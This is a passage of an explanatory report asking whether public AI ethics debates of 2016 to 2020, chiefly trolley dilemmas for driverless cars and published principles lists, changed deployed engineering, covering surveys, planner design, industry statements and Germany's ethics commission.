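# Did public AI ethics debates change how deployed systems were engineered?

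## The public debates of 2016 to 2020 and how to test their influence

The ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how people ought to build and use software that does work normally requiring human intelligence. Philosophers and computer scientists had long discussed the subject, but it became a public debate between about 2016 and 2020. Much of that debate was about whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting somebody, and about what values AI of every kind should respect. Companies, governments and professional bodies responded to the debate over values by publishing dozens of lists of principles. Those lists are not evidence that the software people used had changed, because a company can publish principles without changing its code.

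### Dilemmas for driverless cars

The argument about cars comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967 while writing about abortion, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later named and developed it. A runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Small changes to the story shift people's judgements in ways that are hard to explain with a single rule. More broadly, a trolley dilemma is any case in which every available action harms someone and the agent must choose whom.

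Driverless cars appeared to turn the thought experiment into a design problem. Such a car has a planner, the software that uses sensor data to choose its path and speed, and somebody writes that software long before any emergency. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked survey participants about such emergencies. In all their studies, participants thought it morally better for a car to sacrifice its passengers when that would save more pedestrians. But participants showed no comparable wish to buy such a car, especially when they pictured family members riding in it. They also disapproved of regulations requiring this programming. The surveys measured attitudes and did not test whether any real planner ever has to make this choice.

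President Barack Obama raised the dilemma in an interview with *Wired* that went online on 12 October 2016, according to MIT News. He described a car that can swerve to miss a pedestrian but might then hit a wall and kill its occupant. "It's a moral decision, and who's setting up those rules?" he asked. The passage also appears in the Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence*. By then, researchers were collecting the public's judgments on such crashes through an online experiment, the Moral Machine. Anyone who took this as a demand on engineers would presumably want the car's planner to have a rule for choosing among possible victims, or at least want the maker to state publicly which rule it had adopted.

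### The wave of principles documents

A principles document is a published list of values, such as fairness or accountability, that an organisation says should govern AI. The standard count, from *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), is 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18, and the United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third. The search covered five European languages and left out legislation and official standards.

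The table lists some of the better-known documents. The exact dates come from Jobin and colleagues. The two entries with only a year come from Hagendorff's 2019 review, *The Ethics of AI Ethics*.

| Date | Document | Issuer |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2016 | Tenets | Partnership on AI, an alliance of technology companies |
| October 2016 | Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence | Executive Office of the US President |
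| 30 January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit |
| June 2017 | Automated and Connected Driving | Ethics commission of the German transport ministry |
| 3 November 2017 | Montréal Declaration | Université de Montréal |
| 12 December 2017 | Ethically Aligned Design, version 2 | IEEE, a professional body for engineers |
| 9 April 2018 | OpenAI Charter | OpenAI |
| 7 June 2018 | Our Principles | Google |
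| 9 June 2018 | Charlevoix Common Vision | Leaders of the G7 |
| 25 March 2019 | Ethically Aligned Design, first edition | IEEE |
| 8 April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | Expert group of the European Commission |
| 2019 | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence | OECD |
| 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |

The lists look alike. Transparency appears in 73 of the 84 documents, justice or fairness in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. But Jobin and colleagues found that the issuers disagreed about what these words meant, why they mattered, to whom they applied and how anyone should put them into practice. Some recommendations even pull against each other. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, for example, and yet it is hard to gather them while giving individuals more control over their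 data. Only three of the documents addressed developers or designers alone. Hagendorff, who compared 21 major guidelines, found technical explanations in just two, and few even there. He also noticed that the guidelines paid little attention to trolley problems, so the two strands of the debate mostly ran side by side. (His sample did not include the German commission's report, which is about cars.)

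Later counts are higher. The *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), compiled by the non-governmental organisation AlgorithmWatch, reached 173 entries and stopped taking submissions in April 2024. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of the little over 160 entries then listed. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) gathered 200 documents from 37 countries for *Worldwide AI Ethics* and judged most of them generic and non-binding. These totals don't measure growth, because the collectors used different inclusion rules. Corrêa's team, for instance, included software tools and binding regulations as well as lists of values.

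### What is already known about the effect of guidelines

Hagendorff argues that guidelines "most often" do not change what people in AI decide. His most direct evidence is a 2018 experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers short scenarios on matters such as user data, code quality and honesty towards a customer. Some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and others did not. The two groups' answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any scenario.

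That evidence is good but narrow, because the participants answered questions about imaginary situations and did not build a product. A code of ethics might change no reader's private judgement and still matter, because a manager could copy one of its clauses into a product requirement. The literature on obstacles is also thin. Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI*, reviewed 27 studies and found that the most frequently reported obstacles were lack of ethical knowledge, in five studies, and vague principles, in three. Hagendorff's pessimism may well be right, but testing it requires examining deployed systems.

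### What counts as a change

A deployed system is software or a vehicle in use by or among the public. This includes cars being tested on public roads, because they can kill bystanders, but excludes research prototypes. An engineering change is a documented alteration to code, training data, a model, a ranking weight, a requirement or a test that governs a deployed system. A product decision is a company's choice to launch, withhold, restrict, alter or withdraw a product or feature. A company can make a product decision without an engineering change. For example, it can stop selling face analysis software to one class of customer without altering the model.

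It helps to sort effects into four levels:

1. A public statement: the company publishes principles, or an executive gives a speech about them.
2. A new internal process: the company sets up a review board, a training course or a checklist for launches.
3. A changed artefact: engineers alter the code, the data, the model or the tests, which is to say that they make an engineering change.
4. A changed outcome: cars hit fewer pedestrians, or the software makes fewer errors about the people it used to get wrong.

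An effect at one level does not guarantee an effect at the next. A review board can approve everything it reviews, and engineers can retrain a model without reducing its errors. An effect can also skip levels, since withdrawing a product can change outcomes without changing any artefact. The line between process and artefact depends on whether a requirement governs the system. A checklist that staff fill in and file is a process, whereas a test that a release must pass counts as an engineering change.

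### Routes of influence

Public debate is only one way an outside concern can reach engineers. It works by getting managers and engineers to act voluntarily, either because the arguments persuade them or because they worry about what customers and colleagues will think.

An audit is a structured test of a system against a stated measure, run by people inside or outside the company. It gives engineers a result they can try to improve.

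An incident investigation starts from a specific failure. A regulator, an independent investigator or the company itself works out what happened and records it in an incident report. For vehicles, this may lead to a recall, in which the company formally notifies a safety regulator that a product is defective and provides a remedy. For driving software, the remedy is often an update.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or change conduct because of harm caused. A company may change a product only because its lawyers expect a claim.

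Regulation means binding rules from a public authority, and it can apply before anyone has been harmed. In internal work, a company's engineers and researchers find a problem during ordinary development and fix it without outside pressure.

These routes can combine. If newspapers take up a question and a parliament then passes a law on it, the debate had an effect, but the law compelled any change in engineering. An accurate account credits the debate and the law separately.

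### Four tests of cause

If engineers changed a deployed system after a debate about it, four tests help to decide whether the debate influenced the change.

The first test is timing, because it is easy to check. The change has to come after the debate, and the company must not have planned it already. A change that fails this test is very unlikely to have been caused by the debate, but passing is only weak evidence of influence, since software companies change their products every week.

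The trace test requires a record that links the debate to the change. Engineering logs, sworn testimony and regulatory filings are stronger evidence than blog posts because they were not written to impress the public.

Specificity means that engineers made the change people in the debate wanted. This is easier to check for the trolley debate than for the principles documents, because a planner either contains a rule for choosing among victims or does not, while almost any improvement to a product fits under a word like "fairness".

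Comparison means finding similar systems that the debate did not cover. If they changed in the same way at the same time, the debate probably did not cause the change. This would be the most persuasive of the tests if good comparisons were easier to find.

In an invented case, a company runs driverless shuttles in a city, and in 2017 the local papers argue about whether a shuttle should swerve into one pedestrian to spare three. In 2018 the company updates the planner so that shuttles slow down earlier near crossings, and a blog post presents the update as part of its commitment to ethical AI. The update came after the debate, but a planning document from 2015 already lists earlier braking, so the claim of influence fails on timing. The blog post is a trace of sorts, but the engineering log gives a near miss at one crossing as the reason for the update. The claim is also weak on specificity,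 because the papers wanted a rule about whom to hit, and the update instead makes hitting anyone less likely. Finally, a maker of warehouse vehicles that no newspaper had written about introduced the same braking in 2018.

So internal work led the company to change an artefact, and perhaps an outcome, and the near miss may have sped up that work. The debate's one effect was on the wording of the blog post, which is a public statement, the lowest of the four levels.

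### Limits of the method, and where to look

Commercial code is mostly secret, so outsiders tend to learn of a change because the company announced it or was legally required to report it. A recall produces a dated public filing, but if an engineer reads an article about bias and relabels a dataset the following week, nobody outside the company will see any record of why. Investigations and liability will therefore look somewhat more influential, relative to public debate, than they really are.

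Another bias runs the opposite way, because companies write most of the accounts of their own conduct, and crediting a change to their principles is more flattering than crediting it to a lawsuit. Measurements by outsiders before and after a change help with both biases, though they show only that a product behaves differently, not why. Pressures also tend to arrive together. When a company faces bad press, a lawsuit and a regulator's questions in the same month, researchers can often conclude only that the press contributed to the change.

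Influence through hiring and education is the hardest to detect. AlgorithmWatch argues that guidelines should not be underestimated, because they shape research projects and expectations. As an example, it says that companies and institutions now discuss algorithmic bias almost by default when they introduce AI systems. Discussion alone doesn't show that engineering changed, but an engineer who learned about bias as a student may build differently ten years later, and no one would find the course recorded in a change log. A negative result on the four tests therefore means only that nobody has documented an effect, not that there was none.

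These considerations guided the choice of cases. Driverless cars are an obvious choice because the trolley debate concerned one component of one kind of machine, and a German government commission examined the question. Cars also crash, and their makers face recalls and lawsuits, so several routes of influence can be compared on the same type of product. Company principles are worth tracing into product decisions because the organisation that wrote them also controls the product and doesn't need to persuade an outsider. In face analysis, Gender Shades tested named commercial products, which can be compared before and after the audit. Online platforms add filters and ranking systems, which internal researchers, lawmakers and litigants all had some ability to influence.

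Public debate was likely to have an effect in several of these cases, and a fair search has to include them. If it did not change engineering even under favourable conditions, it probably did little elsewhere. But an effect in these cases is weak evidence about ordinary products that journalists never covered, and cases selected this way cannot be used to estimate how often public debate changed engineering.

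## Trolley dilemmas and the software of driverless cars

*Science* published the surveys of Bonnefon and colleagues in June 2016, the same month the Moral Machine website opened. Together they supplied quantitative data for the trolley debate. Both rested on the claim, made by Bonnefon and colleagues, that a driverless car's programming would have to include rules for trolley dilemmas even if they never arose. If that is right, every driverless car has an answer to the trolley problem in its code, and the public could reasonably ask to see it.

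### What the public said it wanted

The six surveys ran online between June and November 2015, with American participants who earned 25 cents each. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in a second survey, of 451 people, approval was only 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.

People were much less willing to buy a car that minimised casualties than one that protected its passengers. In one survey, 259 people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each type of car on a 100-point scale. The median was 19 for the car that minimised casualties and 50 for the one that protected its passengers. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median was 21 for a car that the government required to minimise casualties and 59 for one with no government rules on the matter.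 Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a requirement might cause more deaths than it prevented, by putting people off a safer technology. A carmaker could also conclude from these figures that it should keep quiet, because promising to protect pedestrians would lose buyers and promising to protect passengers would offend everybody else.

The Moral Machine was far larger, collecting 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018, *The Moral Machine experiment*). Visitors chose whether a car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve. Each outcome killed one group of up to five characters and spared another. Of the 13 dilemmas in a session, one was entirely random and the other twelve tested six traits of the characters, with two dilemmas each for species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status.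 The site also varied whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether sparing a group meant swerving.

Because these nine factors varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over the others. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" cluster made up largely of Latin American countries.

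Awad and colleagues admit that the visitors chose to take part and may not represent their countries, and that the scenarios are technologically unrealistic because the car knows for certain who everyone is and who will die. They also point out that the preference for the young conflicts with a rule from Germany's ethics commission against distinguishing between people by personal features. So even a government that wanted to follow public opinion would have had trouble turning the results into a specification.

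Awad described the original purpose of the Moral Machine as purely descriptive, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), but some researchers had already used its data to build a decision procedure. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18,254,285 of the comparisons, by 1,303,778 voters, to model each voter's preferences and combine them into a single model that picks the winning option in a new dilemma. The debate seemed to call for this kind of procedure, although it needs to know who the potential victims are. Researchers have since used the data outside driving too. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the scores of four countries as a yardstick for robots that run on language models. These are all research uses, and software for a car on the road has to work with what the car's sensors provide.

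### How the industry replied in 2016

In August 2016, Andrew Chatham, an engineer at X, the division of Google's parent company Alphabet that was developing its self-driving car, said that the cars had never encountered a trolley dilemma. He said that encountering one would usually mean the software had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier, and that his job was to prevent that mistake. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* quotes him as saying that if it happened anyway, "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'". He gave two technical reasons for braking. The system's confidence is higher for things directly ahead of the car than for things to the side, and the system controls the car more precisely when braking than when swerving. He did not say what the car would do in the rare cases where braking was not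 the answer.

On 7 October, according to Motor Authority, *Car and Driver* reported that Mercedes-Benz's future self-driving cars would put their own occupants first. Its source was Christoph von Hugo, the company's manager of driver assistance and active safety, who said, "Save the one in the car." His reasoning was less callous than the headlines suggested, as Morris (2016) explains in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*. He argued that a car that sacrifices itself can't predict what will happen next to the people it spared, so it should save those it can certainly save. This argument depends on uncertainty and doesn't assume that passengers are worth more.

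The parent company, Daimler, replied that the magazine had misquoted him. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed the full correction. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems have the right to weigh the value of human lives, and that German law does not allow a decision in favour of one person and against another. It also said that it had never decided in favour of occupants, and that its developers were working to avoid dilemmas altogether through a "risk-avoiding operating strategy".

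Daimler's correction was a public relations reversal under public pressure, but it described the same engineering as von Hugo's remark. He had been talking about cars that did not exist yet, and in the same interview he said that "99 percent of our engineering work" went into preventing these situations. The debate's demonstrable effect on Daimler was a public statement. In it, Daimler promised to implement the law and whatever society came to accept, which gave public opinion at least nominal influence over its cars.

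### How a planner chooses a path

Chatham's answer makes more sense given that the software works with uncertain estimates. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) describes a car that estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. The car must then decide whether to change lanes. Planning software makes decisions like this all the time, but the Moral Machine has no such scenario.

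Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a research planner whose ethical weights are unusual but whose basic cycle is a common one:

1. The planner generates many candidate paths from the car's present position and speed.
2. A prediction model estimates where every other road user will go, as a spread of probabilities around the most likely route. From this the planner calculates the chance of a collision along each candidate path.
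3. Each path receives a cost, which goes up with risk, delay and discomfort.
4. The car starts along the cheapest path. One time step later the planner begins again with fresh information.

Risk here means the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. Goodall takes an illustration from a Google patent, in which a car is waiting behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. It could move into the left lane to see better. The patent lists what might go wrong there:

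| Bad event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle approaching in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses its present camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
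| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The penalties add up to 58, or to 8 if the car does not plan to turn right. The planner would weigh that total against the value of seeing the light. The penalty for spoiling a right turn is fifty times the penalty for endangering a pedestrian, because the first is certain and the second has a probability of one in 100,000. Goodall cautions that the figures are only examples and that Google may never have used such a system. They do show where such a system would contain a value judgement, since somebody decided that hitting a pedestrian is five times as bad as colliding with an oncoming vehicle. But the table has one row for all pedestrians and does not distinguish between them.

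The planning cycle doesn't require a ranking of people. One of the candidate paths always has the lowest penalty, even when all of them are terrible, so the planner never needs a special rule about victims. Bonnefon and colleagues were right that the programming must settle what the car does, but a set of penalties can settle it without any rule written for dilemmas. A ranking would also require the car to recognise ages and occupations reliably and to predict who would survive each impact. It would create a legal problem too, since a written preference for one kind of person over another would help a claimant's lawyer. Outsiders cannot inspect commercial planners, so the absence of such a ranking from deployed cars is an inference from published designs and company statements. I would think it a fairly safe inference if not for that secrecy.

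The way the software weighs dangers still determines how much risk each road user bears. This is an ethical question about deployed software, but it is very different from a trolley dilemma. Goodall describes another patent, for a car travelling between a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To keep overall danger low, it moves away from the truck and towards the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes as a result and drivers of small cars slightly more, though nobody asked either group.

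### A safe distance, from the law of negligence

Some engineers wanted firmer guarantees than a sum of costs can give. Human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, assumed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that by test driving would take roughly thirty billion miles, and any change to the planning code would mean starting again. They therefore proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that engineers could check mathematically.

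The rules formalise the duty of care, the tort law principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Under them, a car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others have not given. It must be careful where visibility is poor and avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

The first rule yields a minimum following distance. It assumes a bad case: the car in front brakes as hard as the model allows, while the car behind speeds up for the whole of its response time and only then brakes, fairly gently. The safe distance is the gap that still prevents a collision:

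$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at no less than $b_r$, and the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

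Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

- During the response time the rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed, plus 0.25 metres from accelerating.
- It is now moving at 21 m/s and needs 21² ÷ 8 = 55.125 metres to stop.
- The front car needs 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres to stop.

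The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres, or about 40. If the gap falls below this, the rear car must respond as the model prescribes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that it will then never hit the car in front, as long as the front car behaves as the model assumes.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the 25 metres would no longer be subtracted and the gap would grow to about 65 metres. If instead the rear car could count on braking at 8 m/s² itself, about 13 metres would be enough. Larger gaps are safer but hold up traffic, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the values, which invites public debate about braking rates rather than trolley dilemmas.

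The model was designed to keep a car from causing accidents, and it assigns blame to whoever failed to respond properly. Its stated source is tort law, which suggests that the influence came through liability. *Vision Zero* (2019) later proposed a variant for assisting human drivers. Neither proposal is by itself evidence of what deployed cars do.

### What companies and engineers say

Martinho, Herber and colleagues carried out the most systematic search for the trolley problem in industry for *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (2021). They reviewed 238 academic papers on the ethics of driverless cars and found that more than half mentioned the trolley problem. They then turned to the 66 companies that held permits to test driverless cars in California in June 2020. They could find suitable business and technical reports from only 29 of these companies, 86 documents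 in all, which they read and then searched for keywords with software.

None of the documents described a trolley case. The companies accepted that crashes would still happen, and they wrote at length about "edge cases", rare and dangerous situations that they mostly test in simulation. A typical concern was a child hidden behind a parked car, and the remedy was to drive slowly enough to stop. Nuro, which builds delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closest to describing a dilemma. It wrote that in an unavoidable collision, its vehicle could put the safety of humans and occupied vehicles ahead of its own contents. Nuro may have been frank about this because few people would object to sacrificing cargo.

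Martinho and colleagues point out that companies curate these reports for investors, customers and regulators. If a report doesn't mention a rule about victims, the company may still have one. A company without such a rule would have nothing to report, while a company with one would have reason to leave it out after what happened to Mercedes-Benz. The reports can show that the debate did not become part of how companies publicly explain their engineering, but not what is in the code.

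Interviews partly bypass public relations departments. For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, including 33 who had worked directly on developing driverless vehicles and three at regulatory bodies. The interviews presented two scenarios. In one, the car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve and kill a pedestrian on the pavement. After each answer, the interviewers changed the details, for instance by adding people or making somebody younger, to see whether the expert's answer would change.

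The experts disagreed. Thirteen kept their view in both scenarios, eight changed it in both, and eight changed it in only one. Eleven wavered without settling on a new position, and the remaining six avoided the question. One of these six said he would want the car to distribute risk according to several principles, which is arguably the best engineering answer any of the experts gave.

Seventeen experts cited the number of lives at stake, and ten cited obeying the rules of the road. Some of the arguments about numbers were technical. One expert would steer towards a single person rather than a group because software can predict one person's movements more easily.

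The interviewers drew out these opinions with imaginary cases, and an engineer with a view about the boulder may not have written any code for it. But if the people who build these vehicles disagree this much, the industry probably hasn't quietly adopted a common answer. Expert attention has meanwhile moved towards ordinary driving. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist, with an empty opposite lane but a double yellow line that the car may not cross. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the traffic rule.

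### Whether the dilemmas matter to design

Many philosophers share the engineers' impatience with trolley cases. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma, and that one moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids add that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Others object that trolley cases assume engineers write moral rules into a car from the top down, or argue that the values in its software are a matter for political compromise.

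Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects all of these arguments. He answers the claim that the cases will not happen by pointing out that no gas is ideal either, yet we learn a good deal about real gases from the ideal gas law. A simplified case can isolate a feature that also matters in messy cases. He imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving many, or brake and let the skid continue. If minimizing harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Most people would presumably think braking is permissible, so the difference between doing harm and allowing it seems to matter too.

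On risk, he replies that a car that weighs outcomes by their probability still needs a measure of how bad each outcome is. Trolley cases help to decide what belongs in that measure. In the terms of the Google patent, they are relevant to the severity column but not to the probabilities.

Keeling's defence of the thought experiment is good, but it concedes most of the engineers' argument. He agrees that trolley cases will not make cars better at avoiding harm, and he says they are not a programming tool. Whether they should inform a planner's values is a separate question from whether they did. Mobileye's rule about avoiding an accident without causing another already forbids accelerating into the motorcyclist, and Mobileye presented that rule as common sense under the duty of care.

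A better objection to the industry's position comes from Chris Gerdes, a professor emeritus of mechanical engineering at Stanford. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he accepts that companies do not program trolley problems. But he says it is still fair to ask what a car would do in an unavoidable collision, because it will behave in some way, whether somebody designed that behaviour or it emerged from other rules.

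### Ford's requirements

In 2015, as Goodall recounts, Gerdes and a colleague had proposed a different answer: a car that would avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Goodall objected that such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, when braking would have led to a slow and much less severe crash.

Gerdes and collaborators at Ford later based their answer on traffic law and how courts interpret it. Under this approach, a driverless car owes a duty of care to everyone on the road. It obeys the traffic code unless it has to break it to avoid a collision, so it may cross a double yellow line to miss a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way. If somebody else creates the emergency, say by running a red light, the car must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person without involving anyone else in the crash.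 It may not swerve into a law-abiding driver, even to reduce the total harm. Gerdes also thinks a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability.

Of the work described here, this is the best candidate for a case where the debate influenced a real product. It addresses the dilemma directly, drew on discussions with philosophers and lawyers, and involved a carmaker. Gerdes said in January 2023 that Ford was using it to develop some requirements for automated vehicles. If any of those requirements governed a deployed system, that would count as an engineering change.

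The evidence does not show that the debate changed a deployed vehicle. The interview describes requirements in development and names no vehicle built to them, so the documented influence extends only to Ford's drafting work. According to Gerdes, the project also grew out of Ford's corporate policy of always following the law and the question of whether that policy applied to automated driving. Under the resulting approach, the car does not compare possible victims at all, although the trolley debate was about how it should. At most, the debate helped raise a question that the project then resolved by relying on the law.

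### A planner built on ethical principles

The link to the public debates is much clearer in the research planner developed by Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. They cite the surveys, the Moral Machine, the German ethics commission and a European Commission expert group. They share the surveys' concern that buyers' preferences will push manufacturers towards cars that protect their passengers at everyone else's expense. To address this, they include the distribution of risk in the planner's cost function.

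For each candidate path, the planner estimates the risk to every road user. It calculates the severity of a possible collision from the masses and speeds involved and the angle and area of impact, without using age or gender. It rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no alternative. It also scores paths on four further principles: keep the average risk low, keep the risks to different people similar, keep the worst possible injury small, and give somewhat less weight to the risk to people responsible for the danger.

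An invented example shows how two of these principles can conflict. On path A, the risk is 0.010 for a cyclist and 0.002 for the car's passenger. On path B, it is 0.006 for the cyclist and 0.007 for the passenger. Path A has the lower average risk, 0.006 against 0.0065, but path B has the smaller gap between the two people, 0.001 against 0.008. If both principles carry equal weight, adding the average and the gap gives 0.014 for path A and 0.0075 for path B, so the car takes path B. This raises the passenger's risk to lower the cyclist's, without requiring anyone to choose a victim.

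Geisslinger and colleagues compared this planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Across 2,000 simulated scenarios, the highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower than with the selfish planner. The simulated crashes were less conclusive, since total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same as with the selfish planner. The tests also left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

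The debate did change some software, but that software was a research prototype run in a simulator. Geisslinger and colleagues released the code for anyone to use and report no deployment on the road. A manufacturer could have adopted something similar without saying so, but it would first have had to choose the weights, which the researchers set equal for their tests and otherwise left for society to decide.

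## Germany's ethics commission and the law that followed

Even if carmakers had no rule about victims, a legislature could impose one, and Germany's came closest to doing so. Alexander Dobrindt, the federal transport minister, appointed an ethics commission on automated driving in July 2016, a month after *Science* published the surveys of Bonnefon and colleagues. The commission started work that September and presented its code in June 2017, according to *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) by Lütge, a commission member. Four years later, parliament put part of the code into the Road Traffic Act.

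### Fourteen members and twenty rules

The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) lists fourteen members, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. They included professors of law and philosophy, an auxiliary bishop, and the heads of the national automobile club and the federation of consumer organisations. The two members from carmakers were Renata Jungo Brüngger, who was responsible for legal affairs on Daimler's management board, and Ulrich Eichhorn, Volkswagen's head of research and development. Eichhorn was in a position to instruct engineers, so Volkswagen could in principle have applied the commission's rules to its cars without a law requiring it.

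Most of the twenty rules are about other things. The state should license automated cars only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. Responsibility for accidents shifts towards manufacturers and operators, drivers decide who gets their data, and a car must be able to reach a safe condition by itself in an emergency. Only four rules deal with dilemmas or unavoidable crashes:

- Rule 5 tells designers to prevent dilemmas from arising, above all through defensive and anticipatory driving.
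- Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property.
- Rule 8 holds that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical dispute.
- Rule 9 forbids any distinction between possible victims by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

Rule 9 also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission tried to reconcile the two by arguing that a car programmed in advance to injure as few people as possible could lower everyone's risk, since nobody knows beforehand whether they will be in the larger group or the smaller one. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. But it refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. A car heading for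 five people, for example, may not swerve into somebody on the pavement who was in no danger. If both groups are already in danger, the commission thought it might be reasonable to save as many people as possible, but its members could not fully agree and asked for further studies.

The refusal has its legal source in a 2006 Federal Constitutional Court ruling, made before the debate about cars, that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The case concerned shooting down hijacked aircraft. The commission thought lawmakers should respect that judgment. It also admitted that no car yet had the information needed to compare crash outcomes reliably.

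### How far the public disagreed

Rule 9 predates the Moral Machine's results, which appeared in 2018, but it forbids acting on several of the preferences that visitors to the site expressed.

| Preference in the Moral Machine | Commission's rules, 2017 | Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | Rule 7 requires it | Puts human life first |
| More lives over fewer | Rule 9 forbids offsetting but may allow general programming to reduce injuries | No explicit rule |
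| Young over old, women over men, fit over unfit | Rule 9 forbids it | Forbids it |
| High social status over low | Rule 9 forbids it, though status is not among its examples | Presumably forbids it |
| Law-abiding pedestrians over rule-breakers | Rule 9 protects people who did not help create the risk | No explicit rule |

Part of this conflict comes from the design of the experiment, which made visitors choose whom to save. A much smaller study by Bigman and Gray let participants treat both sides equally. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reports that 61.1% of them preferred to treat people of all ages equally. The share who would save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

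He also disputes a figure in a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who write that 81.6% still wanted to save the greater number. Hölzer says the study's supplementary data suggest the reverse, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and 17.9% the greater number. If he is right, the public's views are much closer to the commission's than the Moral Machine implied, even on the question that divided the commission's members.

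### From report to statute

The federal government responded that August with an action plan (Bundesregierung, 2017). It promised to make the commission's principles for unavoidable accidents, including the ban on grading people by personal characteristics, binding through a legal framework for programming cars.

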